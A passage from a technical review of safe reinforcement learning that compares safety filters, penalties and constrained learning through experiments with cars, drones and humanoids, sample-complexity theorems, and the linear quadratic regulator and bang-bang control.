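Their result also covers the chance constraints of the previous section, which allow some probability of failure. The method adds to each state the largest probability of failure still allowed. With each action, the agent also chooses how to divide that allowance among the possible next states. Suppose the allowance is 0.05 and an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. The agent could allow 0.1 in one state and 0 in the other, since the average is still 0.05. The agent may not give a state less than the lowest failure probability achievable from there. Designers compute those lowest probabilities approximately, so the best return under the filter comes close to the best possible at the chosen risk level, and gets closer as the approximation improves.

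The result Oh and colleagues add covers continuous states and actions, which most robots have, and any filter that meets the two conditions.

### Penalties that reproduce a hard constraint

A penalty can reach the best safe return without a filter. In the two-route example of the previous section, only the slow route satisfies the tightest budget. At any penalty weight above 1, its penalised score is strictly higher than the fast route's, so maximising that score selects the slow route.

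In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove the same for hard constraints on failure states. There is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and achieve the best safe return. An agent that leaves Ω* must fail within a limited time, so a large enough penalty outweighs any reward it could collect before failing.

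The threshold can be high because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the ledge. With a planning horizon of 1, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1, and 39 if it lasts 3. In general, the threshold p* grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's horizon.

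The penalty needed also depends on the reward. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded a simulated satellite only at its target equilibrium, any positive penalty was enough. When they instead gave a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could still collect reward after failure had become unavoidable.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are bounded, the agent starts inside Ω*, and the time to failure after leaving Ω* has an upper limit. It does not extend to constraints that tolerate some risk, because such constraints bring back the ties described in the previous section. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. A very large penalty can discourage exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best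 in practice.

Only a weaker version of the result holds for soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind many of these experiments. SAC maximises return plus a bonus for random behaviour, so its optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly in this setting, although a large enough one can come as close as the designer likes. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem. A designer can therefore train with random actions and deploy a policy that always takes the most probable one.

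### The Car experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using the Car robot on two tasks. In Goal, which the first section described, the car drives among pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for moving fast along a ring inside a wall.

They could not use a perfect filter, because dynamic programming can compute one only for systems with up to about six continuous state dimensions, and the Car has 72 observation dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle. They trained a fallback policy to keep the car out of trouble and built two approximate filters from it. The value-based filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can stop. A stationary car is safe, so this filter never lets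 a dangerous action through, but it may block safe actions after which the fallback policy fails to stop the car.

The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter. Oh and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations during training on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies matched SAC's return. CPO was well below them at 100,000 steps and caught up only when Oh and colleagues ran it to convergence. The faster learning mentioned in the first section occurred on Circle, where the policy with the rollout-based filter also had a higher return than all the others. CPO learned almost nothing there within the training budget, but eventually reached about the level of SAC.

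These results are good evidence that filtering need not slow or harm learning. They are weaker evidence that safety doesn't reduce return, because the SAC baseline's episodes ended at the first violation. Ending an episode early works much like a failure penalty, so SAC may well have had the same optimum as the filtered learners. To measure how much the constraint reduces return, the experimenters would have had to let the car cross the wall and keep collecting reward. Even then the difference might have been small, since the ring lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars.

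The training budgets also leave out the training needed to make the filter. The fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal and 13 times the budget for Circle. The count of zero violations likewise covers only training after the filter was ready. Oh and colleagues point out that a designer can reuse one filter for many tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure states stay the same. The extra training is therefore easier to justify for a robot with many tasks than for a robot with only one.

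### Learning the filter along with the policy

Zhang and colleagues, from MIT and Amazon, avoid the separate first stage with FAITH, a method that trains the filter and the task policy together without a model of the dynamics. One network, the safety critic, estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action if the robot then behaves as safely as it can. A second network generates low-harm actions, which the critic needs for its training. A third, the filter, learns to change the task policy's action as little as possible while keeping the critic's estimate within the safe range. PPO trains the task policy on the filtered results, using only the task reward.

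Zhang and colleagues apply Oh and colleagues' theorem directly to a perfect filter. They state that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one and lacks the theorem's guarantee.

On the cart problem, FAITH scored −220.64, 1.27 below the optimal safe controller, and caused no violations from starts where safety was possible. On a Car-Circle task, all its test episodes were safe across three training runs, and its average return was 19.2. The return fell to 9.0 when the task policy did not train through the filter. This drop supports Oh and colleagues' advice to keep the filter in place during training.

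The hardest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. In the walking task, the robot had to follow a commanded velocity while keeping its whole body out of protected areas representing places occupied by people. In the push task, it was also shoved at the start of each episode. The table compares FAITH with an unfiltered PPO policy and with a simpler filter that treats the robot as a point whose velocity can change instantly. A lower gain makes the simpler filter more cautious.

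| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Push: safe episodes | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simple filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simple filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

The unfiltered policy is a better baseline than the one in the Car experiments, because it had no safety terms and could walk through the protected areas without ending the episode. FAITH kept 97% of that policy's return in the walking task while nearly eliminating violations. The loss of 63 is small but probably not due to chance, since it is about nine standard errors with 4,096 test episodes. However, the standard error reflects variation between episodes, not between training runs. At least part of the loss is probably optimum gap, since a robot told to walk into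 a protected area cannot both obey and stay out.

In the push task, FAITH lost 35% of the unfiltered return. The cautious simple filter lost only 6% and was safe almost as often. Some pushes may make a violation unavoidable, which puts the robot outside Ω*, where the theorem does not apply. FAITH is designed to reduce harm in such cases, and it sometimes makes the robot fall away from the protected area, which earns less reward than staying upright.

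### The reply: perfect filters are rare

Those who hold that safety constraints reduce return can accept the theorem and still object that engineers rarely have a perfect filter. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that filters can become too conservative, or even permit no action at all. It also notes that engineers find it hard to tell whether the excess caution comes from the safety certificate, discretisation or approximation error.

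A filter that blocks some safe actions breaks one half of the optimality proof. Every filtered policy is still safe, but the filter now changes what some safe policies do, possibly including the best one. Yun and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own filter, which accepts an action only if a backup controller could still return the system to a small region that is known to be safe. The returns then satisfy

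best return under the filter ≤ best safe return ≤ unconstrained optimum

and the first two are equal if the filter permits an optimal safe policy.

The first difference can be large. In the quadrotor task, the target loop rose above a 3-metre ceiling, so the quadrotor had to follow it as closely as the ceiling allowed. With a hand-designed backup controller, the typical position error was 1.34 metres. With a learned backup controller, which could recover from more states, it was 0.59 metres. A more standard filter, which could correct only the thrust and not the rotation, had an error of 3.71 metres. All three methods had the same ceiling and kept every test episode safe, so the sixfold difference in error came from how they enforced it.

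Supporters of filtering can answer that better filters will shrink this loss. For a simple vehicle with three state dimensions, Yun and colleagues' learned controller recovered 98% of the largest safe set, measured at a single speed. But Yun and colleagues had an exact model of the vehicle. An engineer with a rougher model has to guard against every behavior consistent with that model, so even the least restrictive filter will block some actions that are actually safe.

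The 2017 shielding paper gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must stay open for at least three seconds at a time. The engineers know only that the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the true inflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe.

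## The view that constraints can help a learner

A constraint cannot raise the best available return, but it can raise the return a learner achieves by narrowing the gap between that return and the best it could achieve. Supporters of this view point to robots that learn faster when a filter keeps them out of unsafe situations, and to a theorem in which obeying a safety limit gives the learner useful information. Other theorems count against this view because they show that a learner may need far more experience to satisfy a constraint exactly than approximately.

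### How a constraint can shrink the shortfall

Suppose a robot has to cross a ledge in ten steps. At each step it can either move forward or drop to the floor, which ends the episode. A robot that chooses at random gets across about once in 1,024 episodes, and until then it learns nothing about the far side. If the designer removes the option to drop, the robot gets across every time. The best policy never drops, so the highest possible return stays the same, and the whole gain comes from the robot getting closer to it.

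The constraint stops the robot from wasting time on behaviour that a good policy would never use, keeps its episodes from ending early, and leaves it fewer policies to search through. But how much this helps depends on how badly the robot would explore otherwise. Even without the constraint, a learner that remembers where it fell and never repeats the mistake needs at most ten falls to master the ledge.

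Action masking removes actions before the agent chooses. A filter would also prevent the fall, but only a mask reduces the number of actions the policy has to choose between. According to the theory described later in this section, the experience a learner needs in the hardest problems with finitely many states grows in proportion to the number of actions, so a mask that leaves two of eight actions in every state would cut the requirement to roughly a quarter. This assumes that the designer already knows which actions to remove.

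A constraint can also force the learner to take actions that reveal how its environment works, which is the subject of the theorem mentioned above. (Constraints that stop a learner from exploiting a badly chosen reward are a separate matter, for a later section.)

### Training a drone through a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured some of these effects on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. A PPO policy controlled the thrust of the rotors to follow a figure-eight for five seconds. At each of the 250 steps it earned exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the target point, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight, and other limits applied to speed, tilt and rotation.

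The safety filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps ahead. It accepted an action if it could find a plan that began with that action, kept the drone within its limits, and ended in a region where a simple backup controller could keep it safe. Otherwise it substituted the closest action that had such a plan.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- the filter corrected the policy's actions during training as well as afterwards
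- the policy lost reward in proportion to the square of each correction, with a weight α
- every episode started from a state that the filter could certify as safe

They trained policies with every combination of these changes, using five random seeds for each. Safe starts greatly improved learning speed and final return. Filtering actions removed nearly all violations during training, and the three changes together gave the best return.

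The table compares policies trained with all three changes ("filtered") to policies trained with none of them ("standard"). Some standard policies lost a fixed amount of reward, β, for each step outside the limits. The returns are averages over 100 safe starting points, first with the filter on and then with it off.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
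|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Standard, β = 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% | 2.7 ms |
| Standard, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filtered, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

With the filter on, the best filtered policy had a 7% higher return than plain PPO. This may be because plain PPO spent five-sixths of its training outside the limits, learning to fly in states that the filter blocks.

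The "filter off" column shows the return the drone could get by ignoring the limits. Plain PPO got 222.1 that way, more than any filtered policy. Adding a filter to that policy lowered its return by 21.9, and training with the filter on recovered 13.9 of this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtered training helps a drone that has to obey the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits raised the drone's return above what it could get without them.

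The remaining loss of 8 isn't necessarily a difference between the best possible returns with and without the constraints. A drone that followed the figure-eight as closely as the position limits allow would never be more than about 12 centimetres off, and would earn at least 97% of the full reward at every step. The limits on speed and tilt may have mattered more, because the drone started each test flight at a random point and had to catch up with its target.

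Adding a penalty without filtered training also produced most of the gain in final return. A penalty of β = 0.1 raised plain PPO's filtered return by 10.1, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the full method. The same was true in flights with a real Crazyflie, where the highest possible return was 375. Plain PPO's return was 263.5, compared with 316.1 for the best filtered policy and 311.7 for a standard policy with a penalty of β = 1.

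The advantage in speed was larger. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return in a tenth of the steps that plain PPO needed, and passed a return of 200 in two-fifths of the steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so in computing time the filtered policies took half as long to reach 80% of their final return and twice as long to reach 200. Steps matter more than computing time when a real robot has to take them. The overhead also shrinks when the simulator is slow. In the more detailed simulation that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare for the real flights, a step took 16.4 milliseconds with the filter and 14.4 without.

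### When the benefit disappears

The drone results agree with the faster learning that Oh and colleagues saw on Circle, which they attribute to the filter cutting out unsafe exploration. But such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate several studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original source code. They found that the comparisons had made the problem easier for the safe methods. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

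They describe three faults in the experiments. Some experimenters gave easier starting states only to the safe agents. Some made the unsafe agents learn to recover from accidents, such as a crash, that would have ended the task in reality. Others tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

The drone experiment avoids the last fault, since Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried four penalty weights for each kind of training, but it is more exposed to the first. The standard policies could start an episode in a state from which no action would keep the drone within its limits, while the fully filtered policies never did. Safe starts were one of the most effective changes. An experimenter could give an unfiltered learner safe starting states too, so some of the improvement may come from practising on the kind of flight that appears in the test rather than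 from having unsafe actions corrected.

The second fault is harder to avoid, because the experimenter has to decide whether to end the episode when an unfiltered agent breaks a limit. If the episode continues, the agent spends time learning about states that don't matter, but if it ends, the agent may get very little experience. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue because ending them at the first violation kept the unfiltered learner from converging. Oh and colleagues ended them, so part of their filtered car's advantage on Circle may come from longer episodes.

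Hamilton and colleagues then ran their own comparison, training 880 agents with PPO and SAC across ten random seeds. They tested four kinds of run-time assurance, an aerospace term for safety filters. PPO benefited more from training with a filter than SAC did. A plausible reason is that PPO learns only from the current policy's own recent actions, so it loses more when many of those actions are useless. The filters most conducive to learning check the state against a precomputed safe set and hand control to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave that set. But they also concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent becomes dependent on it, and that a well-defined reward function is essential with or without one.

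The drone table has an example of each problem. The policy trained with α = 1 had the highest filtered return, 214.1, but its return fell to 31.2 when the filter was off. Raising α to 10 removed the average loss from turning the filter off, but raising it to 100 lowered the filtered return to 202.4, below the returns of both lightly penalised standard policies. Filtered training did not help in that case because the policy gave up too much reward to avoid being corrected.

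### Free exploration

The theoretical case for the view comes from a much simpler problem. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system with a single position x, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target. The controller chooses an action u, such as how much warm or cold air to add, and the next position is

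x′ = ax + bu + w

where w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner does not know a or b. It pays a cost of qx² + ru² at each step, where q and r are known positive numbers, and the expected next position, ax + bu, has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. The learner must obey the limits with high probability from the very first step.

Without limits, the best controller is linear, setting u = −Kx for some constant K. The next position is then (a − bK)x + w, so the learner can estimate a − bK from the data but not a and b separately. With K = 0.5, for example, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with a = 1.5 and b = 2, because both give x′ = 0.5x + w. An unconstrained learner can tell them apart by adding random variation to its actions, but this reduces its return.

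A safety limit can provide that variation. If a and b are both 1 and the upper limit is 0.5, then at x = 2 the linear controller would choose u = −1, which makes the expected next position 1, above the limit. A safe controller has to choose u = −1.5, which makes the expected next position 0.5. In the other system, the same action would make it 1.5 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0. The two systems now behave differently, so the learner can distinguish them after enough such steps. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" because safety already requires the informative action.

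They measure success by regret, the learner's total cost over T steps minus the expected total cost of a benchmark controller that knows a and b from the start. They prove that regret of order √T is possible, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the noise is large enough to carry the system from one limit past the other with some fixed probability. For smaller noise, they prove a weaker rate of T^(2/3). Over 10,000 steps, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464.

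Schiffer and Janson remove the condition on the noise in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025). Their benchmark is the best truncated linear controller, which uses u = −Kx whenever that is safe and otherwise chooses the action that puts the expected next position on the limit. After a short period of exploration, their algorithm determines which of two situations it is in.

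If the noise is small compared with the limits, the system rarely gets near them. The algorithm then uses the best unconstrained controller for its estimates of a and b, and corrects the occasional unsafe action. Over T steps, it corrects at most about a fraction T^(−1/4) of its actions, and each correction adds about T^(−1/4) to the cost. For 10,000 steps, that means at most about 1,000 corrections that add about 0.1 each, for a total of about 100.

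If the noise is large, the limits often override the linear rule, and free exploration makes the estimation errors shrink as 1/√t after t steps. The learner needs this faster rate because errors raise the cost more under a constraint. Without limits, a small estimation error e adds a cost of order e² per step, since the cost is nearly flat around the best value of K. With limits, the learner has to keep a safety margin as wide as its error, which adds a cost of order e per step. An error of 0.1 over 10,000 steps would therefore add about 100 without limits but 1,000 with them. Free exploration reduces the error to around 0.01 by the end, which brings the total back to the order of 100.

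The constrained learner therefore discovers a and b faster than an unconstrained one, but its regret is of the same order, √T. No algorithm can improve on that order in general, because a problem with very loose limits is practically unconstrained, and √T is the best possible rate for unconstrained problems.

As in the theorem about perfect filters, the benchmark already obeys the limits, so the regret leaves out the optimum gap. If the limits raise the lowest achievable cost by 0.1 per step, they add 1,000 over 10,000 steps, none of which is counted in the regret. It is also unknown whether a learner can achieve √T regret against the best of all safe controllers. The proof also requires prior knowledge of the noise distribution, a range that contains a and b, and an initial controller that keeps the system safe while the learner explores.

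### Exact compliance takes more data

Other theorems concern CMDPs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The reward and the cost at each step lie between 0 and 1, and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. After training, it must return, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the constrained optimum.

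They distinguish two requirements. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. The strict case depends on the Slater constant, ζ, which is the limit minus the expected cost of the safest policy and so measures how much room the problem leaves. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of training episodes that suffice are

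- SAH³/ε² under relaxed feasibility
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility

The relaxed figure matches the best possible rate for an unconstrained problem. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 100 when H = 10 and ζ = 1. With 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, the relaxed learner needs on the order of 400,000 episodes and the strict learner 40 million. If the safest policy leaves half as much room (ζ = 0.5), the factor rises to 400.

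The factor comes from the safety margin. A learner that can estimate expected cost only to within Δ has to aim for a cost Δ below the limit. It can do so by running the safest policy instead of the constrained-optimal one, for the whole episode, with probability Δ/ζ. This lowers the expected cost enough, and since no policy's return exceeds H, it lowers the return by at most HΔ/ζ. To keep the loss within ε, Δ must be at most εζ/H. In the example, the learner has to estimate cost to within 0.1, whereas the relaxed learner can be off by 1, and this tenfold increase in precision takes about a hundred times the data.

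In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) had already found the same pattern for discounted problems. Their learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state, so they count queries instead of episodes, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. They also proved that no algorithm can beat the strict rate on the hardest problems. In those problems, a tiny error in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to violate the constraint, which forces the learner to choose a much worse one. Liu and colleagues showed that a learner can also achieve equivalent rates without a simulator, when it has to gather its data by acting.

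Exact compliance also requires more data when a learner maximizes its average reward over an unlimited run, as it does with discounting or short episodes. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) show that strict feasibility in this setting multiplies the data requirement by 1/ζ², where the slack ζ is now measured per step, and they prove that this dependence on ζ is unavoidable. The factor is the same as before, since a slack of 1 over 10 steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is 100.

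Learning may take more samples when there are several constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) proves upper bounds on the number of samples one algorithm needs with d constraints. The bounds grow in proportion to d under relaxed feasibility and to d³ under strict feasibility, so going from one constraint to three would multiply the strict bound by 27. A better algorithm or proof might reduce these bounds.

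"Strict" describes only the learner's final policy. The policies it tries during training may exceed the limit, and even the final policy has to stay within it only on average. The drone's filter and Schiffer and Janson's algorithm are both designed to meet the more demanding requirement of keeping the system within its limits throughout training.

### Reconciling the results

The theorem that gives a safe learner the unconstrained rate is consistent with the one that requires a hundred times as much data, because the data needed scales with accuracy in the same way in both. Regret of order √T averages about 1/√T per step, so a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the average down to ε. The strict bound for CMDPs also grows as 1/ε², multiplied by a factor of H²/ζ² that doesn't depend on ε.

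Liu and colleagues state this factor explicitly, whereas Schiffer and Janson use notation that hides every constant that does not grow with T, including those that depend on the limits. A system with tight limits could therefore have regret of order √T and still have far more regret than the same system without limits. The results also measure different things, since regret includes all the learner's losses during learning, whereas the CMDP bounds count the episodes needed before the learner can return a good policy.

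The more important difference is the information the learner starts with. In a CMDP with unknown transition probabilities, the learner must learn from experience which policies satisfy the constraint, and the strict bound largely reflects the experience needed to learn this precisely. A correct mask supplies that information in advance, leaving an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, to which the unconstrained rate applies, with no ζ in it. Schiffer and Janson's learner falls in between. It starts without the values of a and b, but with a safe controller and the information that a and b are the only two unknown numbers in the system.

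In the drone experiment, the filter contained a very accurate model of the simulated drone, while the standard PPO policies had no model. The faster learning may therefore come partly from the extra information rather than from the limits themselves. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tried CPO, which has to learn about its constraints from experience, and its failure to converge on their tasks is some evidence for this explanation. A cleaner test would give an unconstrained learner the same model, for example by letting it practise in the model before it flies, and compare how quickly it and the filtered learner improve.

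## Whether limits on actions and states bind at the optimum

For most simulated robots, nobody can check whether a limit on actions or states excludes the best policy. Control engineers can check this exactly for a simpler family of problems, where the answer depends on the starting state, the noise and how tight the limit is.

### The linear quadratic regulator

In a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, x′ = Ax + Bu, and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrices A, B, Q and R are known, unlike in the learning problem that Schiffer and Janson studied. The return is minus the total cost, so the best controller is the one with the lowest cost. Without limits, that controller is u = −Kx, and its total cost from state x is xᵀPx, where

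P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The first line, the Riccati equation, is the Bellman equation for this problem.

The constrained version requires every state and action to stay within fixed limits. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the maximal LQR invariant set, which contains the states from which the optimal unconstrained controller obeys the limits now and at every later step. The optimum gap is therefore zero inside this set. From any state outside it, the gap is positive because the unconstrained problem has only one optimal sequence of actions, and that sequence breaks a limit.

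The definition has to cover later steps because a system with momentum, such as the cart in the section on safe learning, can be within its limits now and overshoot them later.

### A worked example

In a one-dimensional example, the state is x, the action is u, the next state is x + u, the stage cost is x² + u², and the limit is |u| ≤ 1. The Riccati equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and the optimal unconstrained controller is u = −Kx, with K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618. This controller multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step, so its first action is its largest. That action is within the limit when the starting state satisfies |x| ≤ 1/0.618 = 1.618, so the limit does not reduce return from any of these starts.

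From x = 3, the unconstrained controller would begin with u = −1.854, and its total cost would be 1.618 × 9 = 14.56. With the limit, the best it can do is apply −1 twice, which takes the state from 3 to 2 to 1, and then use the linear rule. The first two steps cost 9 + 1 and 4 + 1, and the rest cost 1.618, for a total of 16.62. The limit therefore raises the cost by 14%. The same calculation for other starts gives:

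| Start | Lowest cost without limit | Lowest cost with limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 0% |
| 2 | 6.47 | 6.62 | 2% |
| 3 | 14.56 | 16.62 | 14% |
| 5 | 40.45 | 59.62 | 47% |
| 10 | 161.80 | 394.62 | 144% |

The same limit on the same system can thus leave the cost unchanged or more than double it, depending on where the system starts. The increase equals 2.618 times the sum of (u + 0.618x)² over all steps, where u + 0.618x is the difference between the action taken and the unconstrained choice. From x = 3, the nonzero differences are 0.854 and 0.236, so the cost rises by 2.06. Just outside the invariant set, the unconstrained choice exceeds the limit only slightly, so the increase is small.

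The best constrained controller here has three pieces: −0.618x in the middle, and −1 or +1 on either side. Mitze and Mönnigmann (2019) note in *A dynamic programming approach to solving constrained linear-quadratic optimal control problems* that the solution always has this piecewise form, but often has many pieces even for small systems. The constrained optimum is easier to find for a single starting state. He and colleagues describe planning N steps ahead, adding a penalty of xᵀPx for the final state, and increasing N until the final state falls in the invariant set. From x = 3, two steps are enough. Some planners also require the final state to be in the set. Mönnigmann (2019) showed in *On the structure of the set of active sets* that it must then lie strictly inside, since a plan that ends on the boundary may not be the best plan over a longer horizon.

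### Noise

Suppose a random disturbance w is also added to the state at each step, so the next state is x + u + w. The total cost is infinite because the disturbances never stop, but the average cost per step is finite. Without a limit, the best controller is still u = −0.618x.

If the disturbance w never exceeds 1 in size, the unconstrained controller keeps the state within 1.618 once it is there, and the limit still doesn't reduce expected return from those states. But if w is normally distributed, it can be any size. Each step then has some chance of carrying the state past 1.618, where the limit blocks the best action, so the limit reduces expected return from every starting state.

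In a noisy system, as nearly all real systems are, a limit can bind and yet reduce return by far too little to measure. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the state is past 1.618 on about 3 steps in 1,000, and a controller that clips its actions at the limit has an average cost only about 0.03% higher than without the limit. When the standard deviation is 0.25, the state is past 1.618 on about two steps in a billion.

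No controller can guarantee that the state stays within a hard limit, such as |x| ≤ 2, when disturbances are normally distributed.

### Why the best action is often an extreme one

The LQR objective penalizes large actions, so a generous limit on them rarely binds. Many robot benchmarks have no such penalty, and their best policies may take actions at the limit most of the time.

Suppose a cart has to travel 1 metre from rest to rest as fast as possible, with an acceleration of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. The fastest way is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. A cart that could choose only between full acceleration and full braking would still finish in 2 seconds, even though that restriction removes nearly every policy. Halving the maximum acceleration would lengthen the trip to 2.83 seconds, or by 41%.

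Engineers call such switching between extremes bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) derive it for systems whose state s changes at a rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. The reward rate is r(s) − c(a), where c is the cost of acting. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, says that an optimal action must at every moment maximise

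r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s)a)

where p measures how much a small change in each part of the state is worth. Only c(a) and (p · g)a depend on the action, which leads to three cases:

- With no action cost, the expression is a straight line in a, so the best action is +1 if p · g is positive and −1 if it is negative.
- With c(a) = |a|, the best action is 0 if p · g is between −1 and 1, and otherwise an extreme. This is bang-off-bang control.
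- With c(a) = a², the best action is half of p · g, cut off at −1 and 1, so it's often somewhere in between.

The first case also explains why a tighter bound usually reduces return. Whenever p · g is not zero, a small cut to the maximum action lowers return in proportion to the size of the cut.

The principle does not determine the action where p · g is exactly zero, because every action then scores the same. A cart that has reached its target needs an action of 0 to stay there. If only the two extremes are available, it must switch rapidly between them, which engineers call chattering. The switching can be as fast as necessary in continuous time, but a digital controller changes its action only at fixed intervals. At 20 changes per second, the cart could hold its position to within a millimetre, so little return would be lost. A slower controller or a more delicate task would lose more.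 *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor in a narrow gate that alternates between maximum and minimum thrust, and adds the midpoint as a third choice to address this.

### Policies limited to the extremes

Seyde and colleagues tested whether learned policies need any actions between the minimum and maximum. In four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2), they replaced the usual Gaussian policy, which can choose any action in the range, with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each joint. They trained both versions on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots that includes a running cheetah, a walking dog and a humanoid.

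The restricted policies generally performed about as well as the Gaussian ones. The main exceptions were SAC on the two cart-pole tasks, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and DreamerV2 on a task where a finger spins an object. The Gaussian policies also tended to choose extreme actions even without the restriction, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks.

Restricted policies might score about as well as unrestricted ones because the restriction barely lowers the optimum, or because better exploration makes up for a lower optimum. Seyde and colleagues tested this by training restricted policies to imitate a trained Gaussian policy, which largely removes the need to explore. The restricted policies did well on every task except the humanoid. This is good evidence that banning intermediate actions reduces the achievable return only slightly on most of these tasks. However,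 the Gaussian policy may itself fall short of the optimum, so matching it doesn't show that a restricted policy can reach the optimum.

Seyde and colleagues report their results as learning curves. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) gives numerical results for a version of MPO limited to the extremes and for the paper's own method, SGQN, which uses up to nine evenly spaced levels for each joint. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the return across six or seven training runs. The highest possible return is 1,000.

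| Task | Extremes only (MPO) | Up to nine levels (SGQN) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 648 ± 244 | 788 ± 37 |
| Fish Swim | 485 ± 136 | 715 ± 17 |
| Hopper Hop | 203 ± 30 | 257 ± 11 |
| Quadruped Walk | 812 ± 199 | 924 ± 10 |
| Reacher Easy | 959 ± 17 | 962 ± 12 |
| Reacher Hard | 943 ± 17 | 951 ± 16 |
| Walker Run | 738 ± 5 | 713 ± 13 |
| Walker Walk | 967 ± 2 | 957 ± 3 |

The nine levels always include both extremes, so the best nine-level policy is at least as good as the best restricted one. SGQN must therefore have scored lower on the two walker tasks because it didn't learn the best policy available to it. The restricted policies' lower scores on the first four tasks are harder to interpret, because the two algorithms differ in much more than the actions they allow. The restricted runs also varied widely on three of those tasks, which suggests that some trained badly.

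Temporarily restricting actions can even increase return. SGQN starts with three action levels and adds the other six during training. When Nooranbakht and colleagues made all nine available from the start, the mean return on Quadruped Walk fell from 927 to 818, because two of the five runs did poorly.

### Action costs and smoothness

A cost on actions changes the optimum, as in the third case above. On a pendulum task with a quadratic cost, Seyde and colleagues found that the restricted policy kept taking full-strength actions, and incurring their cost, after the pendulum was upright, when small ones would have been enough. Its return was lower than the Gaussian policy's.

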